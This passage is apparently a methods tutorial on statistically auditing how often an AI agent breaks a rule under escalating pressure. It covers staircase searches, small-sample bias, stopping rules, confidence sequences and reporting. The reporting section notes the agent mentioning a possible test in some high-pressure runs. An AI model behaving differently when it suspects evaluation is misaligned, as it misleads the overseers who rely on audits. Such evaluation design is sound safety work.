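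Suppose the thresholds of different wordings have a standard deviation of 1.5 levels and each wording's curve has a slope of 1. If the auditor divides 240 queries evenly among *k* wordings and places every run exactly at the threshold, the standard error of the average threshold is

√(1.5²/*k* + 4/240).

| Wordings | Queries per wording | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 24 | 0.49 |
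| 20 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 6 | 0.27 |

Only the first term depends on the number of wordings, and it is the larger one in every row, so more repeats of the same wordings would help little. *GYROval* (2026) cites a similar result from a statistical model of repeated sampling, in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

The last row of the table is too optimistic, because six queries are not enough to find a wording's threshold and then query repeatedly near it. The scan shows roughly where the average threshold is, but a particular wording's threshold may be 3 levels away, where a run provides only 18% as much information as a run at the threshold. A staircase of six runs also has at most five reversals, and Levitt recommends at least six.

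Extra noise alone would not rule out 40 wordings. Even if poor placement tripled the second term, the standard error would be 0.33, still lower than with 20 wordings and perfect placement. Bias is a more serious problem. If all the staircases start at the same level and are too short to move far from it, their estimates will be too close to that level. Averaging 40 estimates doesn't remove an error they share, and the standard error doesn't measure it.

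One remedy is to use the data from each wording to refine the prior for the next, which is possible only if the auditor doesn't run them all at once. *Knowing what to know* (2023) describes an experiment on human observers in which refining the prior this way from one participant to the next improved the estimates.

The auditor uses the remaining 220 search queries to test 20 wordings with 11 queries each. Eleven answers can't determine a slope, so she has to assume one. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* found in simulations of 30-trial tests that assuming too steep a slope does more harm than assuming a somewhat too shallow one. She expects a slope of about 1 and assumes 0.8.

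Her 20 thresholds average 6.8, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The standard error is 1.6/√20, or 0.36, and the 95% interval runs from 6.0 to 7.6.

### How adaptive queries affect the estimates

She can fit her curves with ordinary software, which works by maximizing the likelihood. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022) show in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* that the likelihood is the same as for a fixed design, because the rule for choosing the next level depends only on the levels and answers already recorded. With enough queries, the estimates still converge on the true values.

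In small samples, however, the observed rate at a level is biased. If *n* is the number of runs at that level and *r* is the observed rate, the bias is

−Cov(*n*, *r*)/E[*n*],

where Cov is the covariance and E[*n*] is the average number of runs.

For example, suppose the agent breaks the rule 80% of the time at some level. If the first run there is a violation, the search moves to lower pressure and never returns. If the agent complies, the search returns for one more run. The average observed rate is then

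0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88.

By the same reasoning, a level with a true rate of 20% would show 12% on average. A logistic curve through 12% and 88% is about 44% steeper than one through 20% and 80% but has the same midpoint.

Kristensen and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with 25 to 100 subjects and 25 to 100 trials each. The staircase overestimated the slope and estimated it with more overall error than a fixed design did, especially in small samples. It located the 50% point about as well as the fixed design or slightly better. The auditor can therefore publish the threshold from her search, but she shouldn't use the search to claim that the agent's behavior changes abruptly.

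According to *Confidence intervals for adaptive trial designs I* (2024), a review of methods for clinical trials, standard confidence intervals after an adaptive trial tend to center on a biased estimate and to contain the true value less often than they should. The auditor calculates her interval from the spread of 20 separate staircases. This avoids the part of the problem caused by dependence between successive runs, which stays within each staircase, but it does not remove any bias the staircases share.

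She would make another error if she used the same search data to find an interesting result and to test it. If all 20 wordings had identical thresholds, chance alone would put the lowest estimate about 1.1 levels below the true threshold, and she might report that she had found an unusually effective wording. *Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) develops corrected intervals for data that an algorithm has both collected and used to choose the comparison. The method assumes Gaussian noise, so it doesn't directly fit yes-or-no answers. It would be simpler to test the suspicious wording on new runs.

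Bayesian posteriors seem to avoid these difficulties because, given a prior and a curve, they depend only on the levels and answers, not on how the auditor chose the levels or when she stopped. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeat a simulation that stops sampling once the odds between two hypotheses reach 10 to 1, or after 25 observations. The odds are still accurate, but the simulation draws the true effects from the same prior that the analysis uses. This guarantee of accuracy can fail when priors are chosen for convenience.

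For convenience, the auditor's prior for the scan treats the threshold as equally likely to be at any level. Under that prior, and with the correct curve, a 95% posterior interval contains the threshold 95% of the time on average over all the levels, but it may do so less often at this agent's actual threshold. Kristensen and colleagues recommend simulating a design before choosing it. The auditor can run her whole plan on simulated agents with thresholds at levels 3, 7 and 11, and with curves that don't match her assumptions, and count how often her intervals contain the true threshold. This uses none of her 400 queries.

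### When to stop

The auditor fixes the number of runs in each part before she starts. Stopping each staircase when its estimate looks precise enough might not help. In *Stopping rules in Bayesian adaptive threshold estimation*, Alcalá-Quintana and García-Pérez (2005) simulated five such rules, including one based on the width of the posterior interval. None did better than a fixed number of trials in yes-or-no tasks. In tasks with two alternatives, most rules were slightly better in short runs, but the advantage disappeared by about 70 trials.

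Stopping rules are more common when the goal is to estimate a rate. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a method for evaluating software-engineering systems, sets a minimum number of runs, a target width for the confidence interval and a token budget. It uses standard intervals, which are designed for a single look at the data and can be misleading when checked repeatedly. Suppose a company correctly states its agent's violation rate, and an auditor checks a 95% interval at five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as it excludes the company's figure. She will wrongly contradict the company about 14% of the time, compared with 5% if she checked only once.

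A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every point in the audit, so the auditor can stop whenever she likes. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe one construction as a betting game:

1. For each possible violation rate, start with an imaginary stake of 1.
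2. Before each run, place a bet that would break even on average if that rate were correct.
3. After the run, multiply the stake by the result of the bet.
4. Keep every rate whose stake has never reached 20.

The stake for the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. For example, a bet against a rate of 50% could multiply the stake by 1.5 after a violation and by 0.5 after compliance. Eight violations in a row would raise the stake from 1 to 25.6, which is above 20 and so would rule out 50%.

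*CELEUS* (2026) combines such intervals with selective sampling and a surrogate model. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the comparison methods. These confidence sequences apply to average scores on a pool of questions, so an auditor would have to adapt them to estimate a threshold.

The auditor's plan allows two exceptions to its fixed numbers. If a probe shows that the model has changed, she stops and decides whether to use the remaining runs on the new version. If the scan finds violations in fewer than half of the runs at the top of the scale, she skips the search and uses the runs planned for it to estimate the violation rate there.

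### What 60 clean runs can show

The company wants to know how much pressure the agent can safely handle. The auditor plans to claim that violations are rare at level 2, so she does her 60 confirmation runs at that level, each with a wording she has not used before. The agent does not break the rule in any of the 60 runs.

This does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 60 clean runs is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

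*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

If none of the 60 runs produces a violation, rates up to 4.9% remain possible at 95% confidence. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs, which gives 5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) recounts that medical statisticians have long warned against treating an absence of observed complications as an absence of risk. With one violation in the 60 runs, the upper limit would be 7.7%.

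The limit applies to the average rate over wordings like the 60 she used. Sixty runs of one message would give the same 4.9% limit, but it would apply only to that message.

A clean result provides very little evidence about lower rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures this evidence by comparing how likely the result is under two rates. Sixty clean runs are 4.8 times as likely at a violation rate of 2.5% as at 5%, but only 1.35 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, so they hardly help to distinguish the last two rates. The auditor would need 299 clean runs to put the upper limit at 1%.

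The test is also hard to pass. If the slope and the spread of thresholds are as she assumed when planning, an average threshold of 6.8 implies a violation rate of about 2% at level 2. An agent with that rate would produce 60 clean runs only about 30% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, an agent would need a rate below 0.4%.

She can stop the confirmation at the first violation, because the result can no longer be clean. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, propose a sequential test that can also stop early when the result is favorable. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. They also found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

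### What to report

Standards for reporting evaluations are still new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's request for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, doesn't cover red-teaming or agent evaluations, but notes that many of its practices also apply to agents.

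An adaptive audit needs a more detailed report than a fixed one because its result depends on more assumptions. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation warns that common analyses may rely on implicit assumptions and misstate uncertainty. The invoice auditor's report should contain at least the following:

| Item | What she reports |
|---|---|
| Scale | 12 levels of pressure, how she ranked them, and the messages at levels 6 to 8 |
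| Wordings | 20 in the search and 60 others in the confirmation, with how she wrote them |
| Target probability | The level at which each wording produces violations in 50% of runs, averaged over wordings |
| Assumed curve | Logistic, with a slope of 0.8, no guesses and a 2% lapse rate |
| Threshold | 6.8, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 7.6 and a standard deviation of 1.6 between wordings |
| Confirmation | No violations in 60 runs at level 2, so a rate of up to 4.9% remains possible |
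| Checks passed | Level 10 showed no dip after 20 more runs; the probes detected no change |
| Checks failed | The agent mentioned a possible test in 6 of 20 anchor runs at level 12 and in none at level 1 |
| Dates and version | November 3 to 10, 2026, with the exact model version and the time of every run |
| Settings | Temperature, tools, system prompt and the method of judging answers |

The auditor should report the failed check in the main text, because it means that violations at high pressure may be more common in real use than in the audit. More runs at the same temperature and with the same scoring method can't average out the effects of those settings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends showing how the result changes when either one changes, unless the evaluators average over several temperatures or scoring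 methods. If the auditor has no runs left for this, she should say that her threshold applies only to the settings she used.

The auditor should also publish her original plan and every departure from it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators disclose whether they tested earlier versions without reporting the results, and what restrictions limited publication. An auditor who searched five checkpoints and reported only the most alarming threshold would mislead her readers even if each search was sound.

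Some messages may be too useful to attackers to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and including that party's statement in the report. The auditor could do the same with her most effective wordings.

### When a fixed design is the better choice

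In this example, the adaptive search improves precision only slightly. If the auditor instead ran each of 20 wordings once at each of the 12 levels, again using 240 queries, the standard error of the average threshold would be 0.40 at best, compared with 0.36 for the adaptive search. Those 12 runs would provide only about as much information about a wording's threshold as four ideally placed ones, but this has little effect on the standard error because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between wordings.

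The fixed design is slightly less precise, but it would let her launch runs at all levels without waiting for earlier results. She would have 20 runs at every level to check for a downturn, a better estimate of the slope, and data for estimating the 20% point later. She could also randomize the order of all the runs, so that a change in the model would affect every level about equally. With wordings this varied and a scale this short, the fixed design is probably the better choice, unless she specifically wants the threshold of each wording.

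If the thresholds of different wordings had a standard deviation of only 0.2 levels, the standard errors would be 0.23 for the fixed design and 0.14 for the adaptive one. The fixed design would need almost three times as many queries to reach the same precision. A longer scale also favors adaptive queries. With 100 levels and the same slope per level, a run at the threshold provides about 25 times as much information as the average run in an evenly spread design.

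A fixed design is also worth considering when the auditor wants an average rate. In Hsu and Shekhar's experiments on synthetic data, choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes gave narrower confidence sequences than more adaptive rules. The adaptive rules relied on predictions from earlier models' results, and errors in those predictions slowed them down.
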